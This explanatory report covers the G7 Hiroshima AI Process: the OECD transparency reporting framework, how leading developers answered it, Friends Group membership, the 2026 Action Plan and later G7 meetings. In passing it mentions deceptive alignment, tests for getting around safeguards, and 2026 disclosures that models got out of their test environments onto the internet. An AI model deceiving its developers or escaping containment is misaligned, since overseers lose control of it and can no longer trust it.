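Bogen and colleagues reviewed 24 reports and also conducted interviews. They were more critical, and their counts show why the reports are hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, which use AI systems in their own products or work. About a third relied on cross-references to answers elsewhere in the same report.

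Most answers were too general to verify. Organisations described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and many did not distinguish between what they already did and what they planned. Bogen and colleagues partly blamed the questions, many of which took the form "Does your organization do X?" A company could answer a privacy question by confirming that it had a policy, without explaining how it removes personal details from training data.

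The length of a report is a poor guide to its content. In the table that Bogen and colleagues compiled, reports range from nine pages to Microsoft's 60. Half have 17 pages or fewer, and no Japanese company wrote more than 18. The second-longest, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, a Canadian company that marked several sections "not applicable" because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

### Three answers to the same question

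Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* in April 2025. The OECD's first question was how they define and classify risks, including "unreasonable risks", a term the code does not define.

OpenAI gave the fullest answer. Under its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks, the company must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks before it releases a model with a "High" capability score or further develops one with a "Critical" score. It also sorts risks by likelihood and impact as acceptable, in need of mitigation, or unacceptable. It lists eight areas it watches, such as help with cyberattacks, unfair treatment of some users, and misuse by third parties.

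Google described a general taxonomy of risks and a separate policy for the most severe ones, the Frontier Safety Framework. The policy relies on "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds that can indicate a higher risk of severe harm. Some levels concern misuse by people, and others concern deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing different ones.

Anthropic answered in one sentence, which referred readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its online Transparency Hub.

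OpenAI's answer is the most useful of the three. It includes a condition for continuing development, which the code itself lacks, and its "unacceptable" risks are close to what the G7 probably meant by unreasonable ones. But OpenAI defined them as risks above its own tolerance and did not say what that tolerance is. "Sufficiently" is equally open to interpretation. Google named its thresholds in this answer but did not explain what a model must be able to do to reach one. It gave slightly more detail in its next answer, on "early warning" tests designed to alert the company before a model reaches a threshold. None of the three companies gave an example of a model that had exceeded its limits or a launch that it had delayed.

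Anthropic's report is brief, but the company's *Voluntary Commitments* page, part of the hub, describes tests for deception and for ways around a model's safeguards, and names outside evaluators. However, a company can change a web page after attesting to its report. Anthropic must have edited this page after filing, because it now mentions the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name the American government's AI institute received only in June 2025. The linked page therefore no longer matches what the company submitted.

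In 32 of its 39 answers, Anthropic only referred readers to other pages. When asked about projects that support the United Nations' development goals, it cited its method for training models to follow human values, which is a different subject. Its report is ten pages long, compared with 28 for Google's and 30 for OpenAI's. Bogen and colleagues noticed the same tendency among foundation model developers more widely. The companies under the closest public scrutiny could have written the most detailed answers, but some preferred to direct readers to documents they control.

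One yes-or-no question in the same section was whether the company uses incident reports, including those of other organisations, to identify risks. All three companies answered "yes", but only Google explained what it meant, in a comment box further down. It listed thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, rewards for people who report security flaws, and an agreement to share information with other developers. User ratings are a much looser kind of incident report than many readers would assume from a "yes".

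### Whether self-reporting rewards polish

The main criticism of the framework is that a company can look responsible by writing a good report. Bogen and colleagues warn that the reports may come to seem like "one more compliance effort or public relations exercise" unless outsiders know how companies carry out the practices they describe. They found that some smaller developers mixed real information with promotion and used the OECD's site to gain visibility. Large companies also did some promotion. For example, when the OECD asked how companies work with others to reduce risks, OpenAI called its own impact assessments "widely influential".

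The answers on secure testing are a better test of the criticism, because later events revealed something about how the companies tested in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that it tested in environments that "meet high security standards", with restricted access, logs and monitoring. Anthropic supplied a link. In July 2026 both companies disclosed that models had got out of their test environments and onto the internet. The 2025 answers may still have been true. OpenAI's was largely about keeping unauthorised people out, and that kind of security may well have been good. But readers could not tell from either report whether anyone checked the connections leading out of a test environment, a gap that a reviewer able to ask follow-up questions might have found.

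It is more accurate to criticize the framework for treating careful and empty answers alike than for rewarding polish. Anthropic's report was the least polished of the three, but the company received the same listing as the others. The OECD does not rank reports, and few customers seem to read them.

One defence of the framework is that it produces public statements people can compare. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, Salesforce, an American software company, presents the framework as a remedy for fragmented AI governance and a commercial benefit to companies that are open. A business choosing between AI suppliers could use such reports to learn how each one tests its products and handles faults.

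The first round only partly bears this out. In their answers on risk, three companies in the same business described themselves so differently that a customer would struggle to decide which was safer. But a public statement has some value even without a comparison. OpenAI has attested on the OECD's website that it will not develop a "Critical" model further without adequate safeguards. If it broke that commitment, journalists, employees and governments could cite the statement against it, and the OECD would have grounds to remove the company from its list. Answers that consist of links lose much of this value because the company can rewrite the linked pages.

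The second reply is that reporting improves how a company works internally. To fill in the form, someone has to ask the legal, security and engineering departments what they do, and may discover that nobody is responsible for a particular risk. The Japanese ministry says participants in the first round described such benefits. *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, an article based on interviews with reporting organisations, calls the framework a "cultural intervention" that leads companies to reflect and coordinate.

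This is plausible, especially for a company that has never written down its AI policies. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from organisations that chose to report and had reason to be pleased with the decision. The published reports cannot show whether it is right, since many of them fail to separate old practices from new ones. Anthropic's report is evidence against it, because a company that mostly lists its existing web pages has not needed to coordinate much. The argument from internal discipline is probably right about smaller or less experienced organisations and weak for the frontier developers, whose conduct was the reason for the code.

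Bogen and colleagues recommend several changes that would keep the scheme voluntary. Companies could disclose whether anyone has independently audited parts of a report, who did it and what they found. They could explain who has the authority to stop a risky project and how independent the safety team is from the product teams. They could also answer inside the form, even if that means copying text from their own websites. This would take almost no effort and preserve a dated record.

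More ambitious changes would conflict with the companies' interests. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 reporting organisations, most of them Japanese, and proposed a system for ranking or scoring the reports. Participants objected, according to Bogen and colleagues. Scores would help readers tell strong reports from weak ones, but reporting is voluntary, and a company that expects a low score can stop. The OECD therefore has to keep the scheme acceptable to the companies.

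### Version 2.0 and the appeal to smaller firms

The OECD tested a revised questionnaire with organisations from seven countries in early 2026. It launched version 2.0 on 28 May, at an industry event in Paris alongside a meeting of G7 ministers. The new version keeps the seven sections, but several questions now combine tick boxes with space for an explanation. Organisations also identify themselves as model developers, application developers or deployers, so they can focus on the questions relevant to their role. They can refer to tools in an OECD catalogue instead of describing them from scratch, and new questions cover AI agents.

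These changes deal with some of the faults of the first round. An organisation no longer has to guess whether the OECD wants it to write as a developer or as a deployer. Readers can count how many organisations report a practice, which was almost impossible with open answers. But the same ticked box can stand for quite different practices, as the three answers of "yes" on incident reports show, so the explanations will matter as much as before. The Japanese ministry also cautions that some questions differ from those in version 1.0, so it will be hard to measure whether a company has improved since 2025.

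The OECD designed the new version particularly for small and medium-sized firms, which had been scarce in the first round. Of the 24 organisations that Bogen and colleagues reviewed, 18 had at least 250 employees, three were medium-sized, none had 10 to 49 employees and three had fewer than ten. Small firms often had no staff to spare for an open-ended questionnaire. Those that build on another company's model could not answer questions about training data they had never seen. During its G7 presidency in 2025, the Canadian government said in a toolkit for small firms that the code's actions on assessing risks, monitoring systems in use and technical standards were especially difficult for them to apply.

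There was also an economic motive. The OECD reported that its deputy secretary-general, Yasushi Masaki, argued at the launch that wider reporting would "contribute to the adoption of AI across industries, sectors and firms of all sizes". The idea is that businesses will buy AI more readily from suppliers they trust. The list of pledges reflects this broader aim, as it includes the Paris transport operator RATP, the online fashion retailer Zalando and many French companies, which are probably interested partly because of France's G7 presidency.

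The number of reports is a poor measure of the framework's success, because only a few companies develop the systems for which the G7 wrote the code. If 50 small firms joined and two frontier developers left, the number would rise while the framework covered less of the danger that the G7 had in mind. More informative measures would be the share of leading developers that report and how many of their answers contain a fact that an outsider could check.

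### First results from the 2026 reports

A full review of the version 2.0 reports is still to come. The OECD first set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for organisations that wanted to be included, and later moved it to 15 January 2027. Its staff have begun to publish short articles on the 31 reports received by September.

The most detailed figures so far concern AI agents. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy them. Their use ranges from a few internal research agents to agent features in thousands of product releases. Twenty of the 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 described how they manage agents over a system's lifetime.

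Only eight assess an agent's whole setup, including its tools, its memory, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. That is a low number given how much of the risk lies in those connections. A wrong answer in a chat window does limited damage, but the same error can do more if the model can send payments or delete files. Size does not seem to be the obstacle, since one of the eight is a firm with fewer than ten employees. It checks what each AI tool could do without human action.

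The companies reported these figures themselves, and a firm that ticks a box may be doing very little. The figures are still more useful than most of what the first round produced, because they also show omissions. Six organisations that build or deploy agents reported no specific practice for identifying the risks. Version 1.0 had no direct question about agents, so readers would not have seen this gap.

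## Which countries belong to the Friends Group and what they do

Governments can show support for the code of conduct by joining the Friends Group, while companies can do so by reporting on it to the OECD. Kishida launched the group in Paris on 2 May 2024, at a side event of the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, which Japan chaired that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took part online, according to slides from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which runs the group. KrASIA's *Japan PM vows to lead international AI rules with new framework* (2024) reports that Kishida promised the ministers that Japan would take the lead on global rules for generative AI through a new framework of like-minded nations.

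The group had 49 members that day and 70 by August 2026. The members include the G7 countries and the European Union, so eight of the original 49 had written the texts they were supporting. The ministry defines the group as a voluntary framework of countries "supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process". This requires very little of a government, so a large membership is weak evidence that the code itself has spread.

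### The members by region

The ministry's August 2026 list had 69 countries and the European Union, 春夏冬 reported. The ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) listed 57 countries and the European Union in October 2025. Switzerland had joined by the end of November. The Philippines, Senegal and Peru had joined by 16 February 2026, according to the ministry's slides of that date. The names of the other eight countries are unconfirmed.

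| Region | Countries confirmed as of 16 February 2026 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| EU member states | Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Spain, Sweden | 27 |
| Rest of Europe | Iceland, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland, United Kingdom | 5 |
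| Southeast Asia | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Viet Nam | 9 |
| East and South Asia | India, Japan, South Korea | 3 |
| Oceania | Australia, New Zealand | 2 |
| North America | Canada, Mexico, United States | 3 |
| Central and South America | Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru | 5 |
| Middle East | Israel, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | 3 |
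| Africa | Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal | 4 |
| European Union | Member in its own right | 1 |
| Joined between 16 February and August 2026 | Names unconfirmed | 8 |
| **Total, August 2026** | | **70** |

Just over half of the 61 confirmed countries are European. All 27 EU states belong, and the EU has its own seat. Together they made up half of the 56 members that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications listed in May 2025, but by August 2026 their share had fallen to 40 per cent.

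*Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* described the early membership as "primarily OECD members", which is still a fair description. The group has included all 38 OECD countries since Switzerland joined. The other 23 confirmed members are more varied and include Bulgaria, Singapore, Laos and Nigeria.

Outside Europe, the group is strongest in Southeast Asia, where every country except Myanmar and Timor-Leste had joined by February 2026. Japan has worked hardest on AI diplomacy in this region. Membership elsewhere was thin, with four of Africa's 54 countries, only India in South Asia, and none in Central Asia, the Caribbean or the Pacific islands.

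### How the group has grown

| Date | Members, including the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 May 2024 | 49 |
| February 2025 | 55 |
| May 2025 | 56 |
| October 2025 | 58 |
| November 2025 | 59 |
| 16 February 2026 | 62 |
| March 2026 | 66 |
| August 2026 | 70 |

Published membership totals sometimes differ by one because of how they count the European Union. Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications put the membership in March 2026 at 66 plus the EU, but the Japanese figure of 66 already includes the EU.

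Expanding the group was one of Japan's two priorities for the process in 2025, along with getting more organisations to report. Recruitment was fastest just before the group's second meeting in Tokyo. Seven members joined between the end of November 2025 and mid-March 2026, more than in the group's first nine months, and four of the seven joined in the last month. An approaching meeting may give officials a deadline for a decision they would otherwise put off.

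The newer members have also changed the group's make-up. The seven countries known to have joined since the first Tokyo meeting are Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt, Switzerland, the Philippines, Senegal and Peru. Of these, only Switzerland is in the OECD. Arab News reported that the United Arab Emirates was the group's only Arab country when it joined in 2024. Egypt has since become the second.

### Who is missing

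China is the most important country outside the group. Its government has not endorsed the process, and its AI developers are not eligible to report on how they apply the code.

Of the 19 member countries of the G20, a forum of large economies, 14 belonged to the Friends Group in February 2026. The other five were Brazil, China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Pakistan, Bangladesh and Ethiopia, each with more than 100 million people, were also outside the group. Some of these countries could be among the eight that joined later, though Russia is unlikely to be.

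Brazil is the most likely of them to join. It was the only country to attend the March 2026 meeting as an observer. That same week, Brazilian officials were in Japan on a training visit with officials from six Southeast Asian members. It is unconfirmed whether Brazil has since joined.

China probably isn't kept out by disagreement over the wording of the principles. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the same phrase Japan uses for the aims of the Hiroshima process. China was among its 123 co-sponsors, along with the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and Kenya, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *AI Diplomacy*. Like the Hiroshima principles, the resolution was general and non-binding, but China has a seat at the UN. In the Hiroshima process, a group without China wrote the texts and then invited others to support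 them.

### How a government joins and what it accepts

The communications ministry's lists, press releases and slides on the group don't mention an application form, an entry test or a vote by existing members. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the country "became a member" at the launch event. Other governments have probably joined by agreement with the Japanese government. There doesn't seem to be a political condition for joining either, since the members include Laos and Viet Nam, which are one-party states.

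Australia's account is a good guide to what a new member accepts. The department called the Hiroshima framework "a voluntary set of principles" and noted that it was consistent with Australia's existing AI policy and with other global principles it already supported. This suggests that joining required no change. The department saw one benefit in the larger membership, because more voices from the Indo-Pacific would be heard on the subject.

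Members support the "spirit" of the process, which is a looser commitment than endorsing all 11 actions in the code of conduct. They do not commit to passing a law based on the code, checking whether their companies follow it, or making those companies report. They also do not have to attend meetings, and many have missed them. The group has no regulatory powers and its members have not agreed to create any, although Arab News reported that it "aims to regulate the usage of artificial intelligence".

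The low threshold for joining lets governments at very different stages of AI policy take part, including some that have no AI law and few staff to write one. Japan wanted a large group, and a stricter test would have made it smaller.

Membership in the Friends Group is easily mistaken for implementation of the guidelines and the code. In *AI Diplomacy*, the foreign ministry writes that implementation "is expanding beyond the G7". The reports on the code only modestly support this. The 25 organisations that had reported by February 2026 came from nine countries: Canada, Denmark, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Romania, South Korea and the United States. No organisation in the other 52 confirmed member countries had published a report. The number of countries with reports has probably risen since then, because many French organisations pledged to use version 2.0. Still, 春夏冬 is right to warn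 that adding members will not in itself produce more reports.

Membership of the Friends Group does not make a country's organisations eligible to report, so a government can join the group and encourage its developers to report, then find that they are not eligible. This matters most for the developing countries that Japan is trying to recruit, because they are the least likely to have joined the OECD or GPAI.

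### Who runs the group and who benefits

Japan runs the Friends Group. The G7 presidency has changed hands since the launch, but Japan has hosted both in-person meetings and keeps the membership list. Yoichi Iida, then a special negotiator at the communications ministry, chaired the first meeting, according to the ministry's slides of March 2025. He still had the title of chair in November 2025, when he was an adviser to the ministry and chaired the OECD's committee on digital policy. The ministry's account of the 2026 meeting lists hosts, speakers and moderators but no chair.

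Between meetings, members exchange information online about their AI policies and industries and discuss the process with companies and academics. This is more useful to governments with only a few officials working on AI policy than to those with large AI departments, because those few officials can learn how others have dealt with a problem before drafting their own policy. Japan presents the meetings partly as training for developing countries.

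Members also get access to Japanese ministers and to the companies. Cambodia, which joined in May 2024, used the second Tokyo meeting to gain access to ministers. Its minister of post and telecommunications, Chea Vandeth, gave one of the two ministerial keynote speeches. He also met his Japanese counterpart, Yoshimasa Hayashi, to review a memorandum the two countries had signed in January, and they discussed digital infrastructure, cybersecurity, training and AI. Japan and Cambodia could have held these talks without the Friends Group, since they already had the memorandum, but the meeting gave the ministers a reason to meet and gave a small country a prominent place on the programme.

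Japan's other offers are harder to link to membership. From 14 to 20 March 2026, the foreign ministry brought AI officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Viet Nam to Japan. The visit overlapped with the Tokyo meeting, but it was not reserved for members, since Brazil is not one. Japan has also set up separate AI partnerships with India, the Southeast Asian countries and Central Asia, and announced training and help with AI governance for Africa. These would probably exist without the Friends Group, so they hardly count as its results.

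Japan has its own reasons for the effort. Its foreign ministry says it wants to promote "the global expansion of Japan's AI business". The communications ministry planned to use the 2026 meeting partly to publicise Japan's model of AI governance and its AI industry. According to the foreign ministry, Tomoaki Shimada, a junior foreign minister, told the closing ceremony that AI was a pillar of Japan's growth strategy and offered to develop AI "ecosystems" suited to each partner country. Japanese firms can sell more easily in a member country that adopts rules close to Japan's, and that country may also be more willing to work with Japan on aid.

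In October 2026, Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told his G7 colleagues that Japan would also use the group to share the G7's values globally, 春夏冬 reported. Members outside the G7 can describe their own policies and raise concerns, but joining the group doesn't give them a vote on the principles or the code, which remain G7 documents.

### The two meetings in Tokyo

The Friends Group has met in person twice, both times at the Hotel New Otani in Tokyo.

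| | 27–28 February 2025 | 15–16 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members at the time | 55 | 66 |
| Members that attended | About 40 | 34 |
| Rank of delegates | Mostly directors-general | Ministerial level from nine countries, officials from the rest |
| Main result | Partners' Community | Action Plan 2026 |

The first meeting was mainly an introduction. The delegates were senior officials at director-general level, according to the *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025) from NICT, Japan's national institute for research on communications technology. On the first day, they visited NICT's headquarters and the electronics company NEC. They heard a video message from Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba, a speech by Matsuo, and presentations from international organisations, including one on the new reporting framework.

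On the second day, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of the Friends Group Meeting*, members presented their AI policies and discussed the risks of AI and what they expected from global governance. The ministry recorded that they reaffirmed the value of cooperation and strongly supported Japan's leadership. Hosts usually report such support in their summaries, and it is difficult to know what the delegates disagreed about. The tangible result was the launch of the Partners' Community.

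Japan co-hosted the second meeting with the OECD and the World Bank, and the programme was larger. According to the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2026), the 190 participants included delegates from 34 members, Brazil as an observer, academics and representatives of 32 of the 38 partner organisations.

Fewer governments attended than a year earlier, although the group had gained 11 members, and the proportion attending fell from nearly three-quarters to just over half. Among the partners, 84 per cent attended. One possible reason for the fall is a crowded calendar, as G7 ministers had met in Canada in December and India had held a large international AI summit in February. A government with a small travel budget could reasonably have skipped the Tokyo meeting. Still, the low attendance suggests that the group is not a priority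 for many members.

The governments that attended sent more senior representatives. Cambodia, Finland, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Norway, Peru and Switzerland sent ministers or officials of similar rank. Japan was the only G7 country represented at that level. Five of the eight visiting countries were emerging or developing economies, and Peru had joined the group only in the previous few months. Senior-level interest was therefore strongest among countries that had no part in writing the code. This is encouraging for Japan's plans, though the other G7 governments seem content to leave the work to Japan.

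The first day consisted of speeches and round tables. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave the other ministerial keynote. The OECD announced the pilot of its revised reporting framework, and the World Bank announced an AI Academy to train people in developing countries. On the second day, the delegates split into four rooms for about three hours to discuss AI governance and the wider use of AI. The moderators came from the OECD, the World Bank, the University of Tokyo and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, which leads much of that country's work on AI governance. Japan then announced the Action Plan.

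### The Action Plan 2026

In the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026, members and partners set out what they would do over the following year "on a voluntary basis". The plan's two strands are AI governance and "social deployment", meaning the use of AI in the economy and public services.

| Strand | Work | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Workshops on the OECD AI Principles and the reporting framework | OECD, Japan, Thailand |
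| Governance | Seminars and round tables | Japan, Egypt, Singapore, Adobe, Anthropic, Asian Productivity Organization, Center for AI and Digital Policy, Google, ISACA, Microsoft, NTT, Rakuten, SaferAI |
| Governance | Information on websites | Anthropic, Autodesk, Asian Productivity Organization, Center for AI and Digital Policy, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, Salesforce, UN Development Programme |
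| Governance | Study of interoperability | Japan, Singapore, Fayston Preparatory School |
| Deployment | Sharing examples and policies | Japan, Anthropic, Autodesk, Business Software Alliance, Center for AI and Digital Policy, Google, Microsoft, NTT, OpenAI, Salesforce, UN Development Programme, GPAI expert centres |
| Deployment | AI Academy courses in Japan | World Bank, Japan |
| Deployment | Programmes for young AI talent | Asian Productivity Organization, Japan International Cooperation Agency (JICA), Microsoft, GPAI expert centres |

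Only four governments (Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt) lead any part of the plan. The other 22 leaders are companies, international bodies and similar organisations, so the plan mostly describes what the partners will do. Many partners wrote their own entries in the annex, some in the first person, and the ministry had been considering such a plan since at least December 2025. The ministry had probably collected much of the content before the delegates discussed it.

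The plan has no budget or targets and does not promise a progress report. About seven of the 20 entries in its annex describe something new and specific. The AI Academy is also new and specific, though it has no entry of its own.

| Leader | New work | Timing in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore, with Japan | Comparison of the code with guidance from ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states; workshop on the performance and safety of chatbots | None given |
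| Singapore | Session on the risks of AI agents | None given |
| Thailand, with the OECD, Japan and the United Kingdom | Second workshop on an OECD policy toolkit | None given |
| Adobe | Seminar on marking the origin of digital content | Second half of 2026 |
| SaferAI | Workshop on modelling large-scale risks from frontier AI | First half of 2026 |
| Fayston Preparatory School | Working paper comparing the reporting framework with the way schools govern themselves | 2026 |
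| ISACA | Round table on professional training | None given |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy | Web page and webinar on the Hiroshima process | None given |
| World Bank, with Japan | AI Academy courses | None given |

Singapore's projects look the most useful. The comparison with the ASEAN guidance could show governments in the region how much of the code their existing approach already covers. Singapore also planned to ask participants in its session on agents to suggest real cases for its framework on agentic AI. This would give other members a small influence on a document that companies are likely to read.

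The Thai workshop follows one held in August 2025. The toolkit, which is still in development, is meant to help emerging and developing economies turn the OECD's AI principles into policy. At the Thai workshop, officials were to test the OECD's prototype and gather Southeast Asian views on it. The workshop offers practical help to the governments that the group wants to attract and, unlike most of the plan, lets them comment on a tool before it is finished.

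Other entries describe expansions of existing programmes. JICA, Japan's aid agency, ran an online AI course for developing countries in 2025 and planned a larger one for 2026. The GPAI centres in Canada, France and Japan proposed to extend their student network to developing countries. NTT offered to share what it had learned from setting AI rules for nearly 1,000 companies in its group. The Asian Productivity Organization listed podcasts, panels, internships and a summit from a programme already under way, though it placed the programme under the Hiroshima process.

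The UN Development Programme's entry is by far the most ambitious. The agency said it would help more than 20 countries with AI strategy in 2026 and mobilise $10 billion to unlock 40 million jobs by 2035. Because it is a large agency with its own programmes, the Friends Group would deserve very little of the credit if the agency met these goals.

Other partners mostly described what they were already doing. KDDI had already set up its website on AI security, and the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, had already launched its policy agenda at events in several markets. Autodesk, which makes design software, listed past achievements. Google and Microsoft described their normal documentation and training. Anthropic's entry covers its Transparency Hub, economic research, safety policy and report to the OECD, all of which were already public. Fujitsu's plans to share research were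 too general to classify.

Collecting existing resources has some value, because a ministry in Dakar or Lima may not know they exist. But counting all 20 entries as new cooperation would greatly overstate what the plan adds. The emphasis on deployment also leaves little room for the most serious dangers the code is meant to address. Only one project description, for SaferAI's workshop, mentions frontier AI.

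The Center for AI and Digital Policy has published its page on the Hiroshima process, with the main documents, a timeline and figures as recent as May 2026. There is no confirmation that most of the other new projects, including Adobe's seminar, SaferAI's workshop and the first AI Academy courses, have taken place. Some may still be to come, as the plan runs until March 2027. G7 ministers welcomed the plan in May 2026, only two months after it was announced, so they were endorsing its intentions rather than its results.

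### The Partners' Community

The Partners' Community is open to companies, public bodies, international organisations and others that support the process and want to help the Friends Group. According to the communications ministry, the community aims to help member governments understand and implement the process and to bring more AI developers into the reporting framework. Partners attend meetings and provide information to governments, but take on no financial or other duties.

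It began on 28 February 2025 with 16 organisations. Seven were Japanese companies (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and five were American (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The other four were JICA, the OECD, the World Bank and SaferAI, a European non-profit that was the only founder from civil society.

The number of partners has grown faster than the Friends Group. It reached 26 by October 2025, when Anthropic, Adobe, the World Economic Forum and the UN Development Programme were among the newcomers. By mid-February 2026 there were 36, including IBM, the accounting firm EY and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. 春夏冬 reported that the ministry listed 52 in October 2026. The two most recent were Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that works on responsible AI, and AI Assurance, a Japanese company.

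The community has only partly succeeded in encouraging reports. Of the 36 partners in February 2026, 17 had reported on the code. Some of the rest, such as the World Bank, do not develop AI and have little to report. But Adobe, IBM, Autodesk and Oracle's Japanese arm all sell AI products, and none had reported in the first round. Eight organisations had reported without becoming partners. Joining the community therefore does not show that a company has disclosed anything about its safety work.

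The companies that advise governments on the process include the developers whose conduct the code is supposed to improve. They know the most about how their systems work, which makes their help valuable to a small ministry, but they also have an interest in persuading that ministry that voluntary measures are enough. The few civil society members provide some balance. In June 2025, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which had recently become a partner, praised the Hiroshima process but urged the G7 to turn its principles into enforceable law. It also called for a duty to shut down AI systems that evade human control.

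## How the G7 updates the process and responds to new risks

Only the G7 members can change the code of conduct, though companies and campaigners can ask for a stricter one. The members have not published an amended version since October 2023, but have instead backed a new version of the OECD's questionnaire. In 2026 they also began to treat frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, as a security problem for several groups of ministers to address.

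### Who decides and who could change the code

Like the G7 itself, the Hiroshima process has no treaty or secretariat. The presidency proposes what to work on. Officials from the member governments draft texts in a working group, ministers adopt them, and the leaders endorse them, usually at their summit. The G7 does not vote, so every member has to agree to each text. The OECD then does the work that needs permanent staff.

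The reporting framework went through all these steps. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, ministers committed to monitoring the code, and the leaders welcomed the work at their Apulia summit in June, according to the Hiroshima AI Process' *News & Updates*. On 15 October the ministers agreed to advance the framework by the end of the year and thanked the organisations that had tested the draft. The final version was ready by 26 December, in the last week of Italy's presidency, and the OECD launched it after Canada took over the presidency.

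The OECD handled most of the 2026 revision. In November 2025, its staff presented the main changes to a plenary meeting of GPAI, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Japan's negotiator asked them to consider small firms and to make the reports easier to read. The G7 ministers commended version 2.0 in May 2026, the day after its launch, though their officials had no doubt seen it earlier.

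This route gives governments outside the G7 some influence over the questionnaire, but they have no comparable way to influence the code. GPAI has many members outside the G7, including its 2026 co-chairs, South Korea and Singapore.

Changing the code would be harder. The G7 set no date for the review it promised in 2023. Ministers negotiated the text and the leaders released it, so a new version would presumably need the same approval, and any member could block it. The OECD cannot add a twelfth action to the code, but it can add questions to the questionnaire meant to monitor it. Version 2.0 added questions about AI agents, so the questionnaire is now more current than the code.

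### Canada's year and the turn to adoption

The process continued under Canada's presidency in 2025, as Japan had asked, but the leaders gave it less attention. At their June summit in Kananaskis, they issued short statements on separate subjects instead of a general communiqué. The statement on AI dealt with AI in public services, small firms, energy and partnerships with developing countries. CADE's *G7 Leaders issue joint statement on AI for prosperity* reported that the statement's main aim was economic growth.

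That statement mentioned the Hiroshima process in two passages, neither of which concerned the dangers of advanced systems. In one, the leaders said they wanted to use the process's results in tools that would help companies and consumers trust AI. In the other, they named the Friends Group in a list of initiatives for developing countries.

The digital ministers kept to the same priorities in Montréal in December. The British government's summary of the *G7 Ministerial Declaration* (2025) has four headings: AI for growth, quantum technologies, the digital economy and supply chains. The ministers also agreed on a blueprint to help small firms adopt AI. The OECD attended as a "knowledge partner" (G7, 2025).

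The process continued through the year largely because the OECD and Japan could carry on their work without new instructions from the leaders at the summit. The OECD was publishing companies' reports, and Japan was recruiting countries to the Friends Group.

### The declaration of May 2026

France made secure AI the first of four priorities for the G7 digital ministers, who met in Paris on 29 May 2026. In their declaration (G7, 2026), the ministers credited Japan with starting the process, and Italy and Canada with advancing the reporting framework. They called the revised framework a "key multi-stakeholder platform" for making companies' approaches to risk more coherent, but did not mention revising the code of conduct.

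The ministers also welcomed "significantly broader private sector engagement" in the framework. The increase was mainly in pledges, many of which had not led to a report by October.

The ministers' most useful new promise was to start talks on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. The OECD and an international network of government bodies that test AI would take part. A common scale would let governments see when two developers classify the same ability differently, which the published reports rarely allow. The ministers also planned further exchanges between experts on detecting AI-generated content, which could help improve a French open-source tool that combines several detectors.

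The vocabulary had changed since 2023. The ministers wrote of "secure, responsible and trustworthy AI" instead of the usual Hiroshima phrase, "safe, secure and trustworthy". They also promised a "pro-innovation approach" to risk. No member has explained why "safe" was dropped, but the new wording suits the United States, which had removed "safety" from the name of its AI institute a year earlier. The change may have had little effect on substance, since the declaration still covered cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

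### Evian and the argument over access

The G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June, days after the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline to comply but disagreed that a possible security problem justified the order, SecurityWeek reported.

Access to American models therefore became a pressing subject at Evian. According to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026), Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued over lunch that sharing them was in the "mutual interest" of both sides. Macron told reporters he had made a forceful plea to the Americans. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reported that the leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners" outside the United States use the most advanced models. Governments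 that need this access are poorly placed to demand stricter rules from the United States.

The chief executives of several AI companies joined the leaders for the last session. John Kirton of the G7 Research Group counted it as only the second formal session with business representatives at a summit in the G7's 52-year history, after a meeting with internet executives at Deauville in 2011 (*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. According to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026), Canada supported the idea, but it led to nothing binding.

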